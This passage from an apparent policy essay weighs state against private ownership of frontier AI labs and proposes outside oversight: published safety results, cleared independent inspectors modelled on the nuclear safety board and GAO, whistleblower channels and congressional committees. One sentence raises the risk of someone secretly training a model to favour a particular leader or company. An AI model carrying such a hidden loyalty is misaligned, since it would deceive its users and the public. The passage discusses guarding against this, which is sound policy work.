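State ownership would make this worse in one respect. A private company can refuse a request, publish its reasons and sue, as Anthropic did. The director of a government lab who objected to the same request could protest internally or resign, and the public might never hear about it. The Freedom of Information Act would apply to a government lab, unlike a private one, but it exempts properly classified records.

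A private lab subject to mandatory security standards can still hide a great deal, and its executives may benefit from secrecy. RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights protects a model from theft, but it also means few people could notice if someone secretly trained the model to favour a particular leader or company. Requiring two people to approve each change does not help if both answer to the person who ordered the change, so one of them could work for an independent inspector instead.

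### Oversight by people with clearances

Outsiders can check what a lab is doing without having the weights. The government could keep the weights, training methods and details of the defences secret but require labs to publish the security level they must meet, the results of most safety tests and the rules they train their models to follow. Outside researchers could test an unreleased model in a secure room without being able to copy it.

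For the rest, Congress could rely on inspectors with clearances who work for neither the lab nor the agency that protects it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board does something similar for government weapons plants. It stations its own staff at several of them and publishes much of what they find about safety. The energy secretary can reject the board's recommendations but must respond to them publicly.

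A president can undermine a body like this by removing its members. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews secret counterterrorism programmes, and left it without a quorum. GAO, the audit office that compared private and government uranium sites, is better protected because it answers to Congress and its head serves a 15-year term. Congress could give GAO's cleared auditors the right to enter any lab under the mandate or any state-owned lab.

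Employees would also need a safe way to report abuses. The law could let them take classified concerns to an inspector or a congressional committee without first asking their managers or the security agency. It should also let someone outside that agency overturn a decision to revoke an employee's access in retaliation.

Congress has overseen a secret technology closely before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint committee and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had excellent access, but it became one of nuclear power's strongest promoters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. For AI, Congress could give the same access to several committees, including at least one with no responsibility for defence or for promoting the industry.
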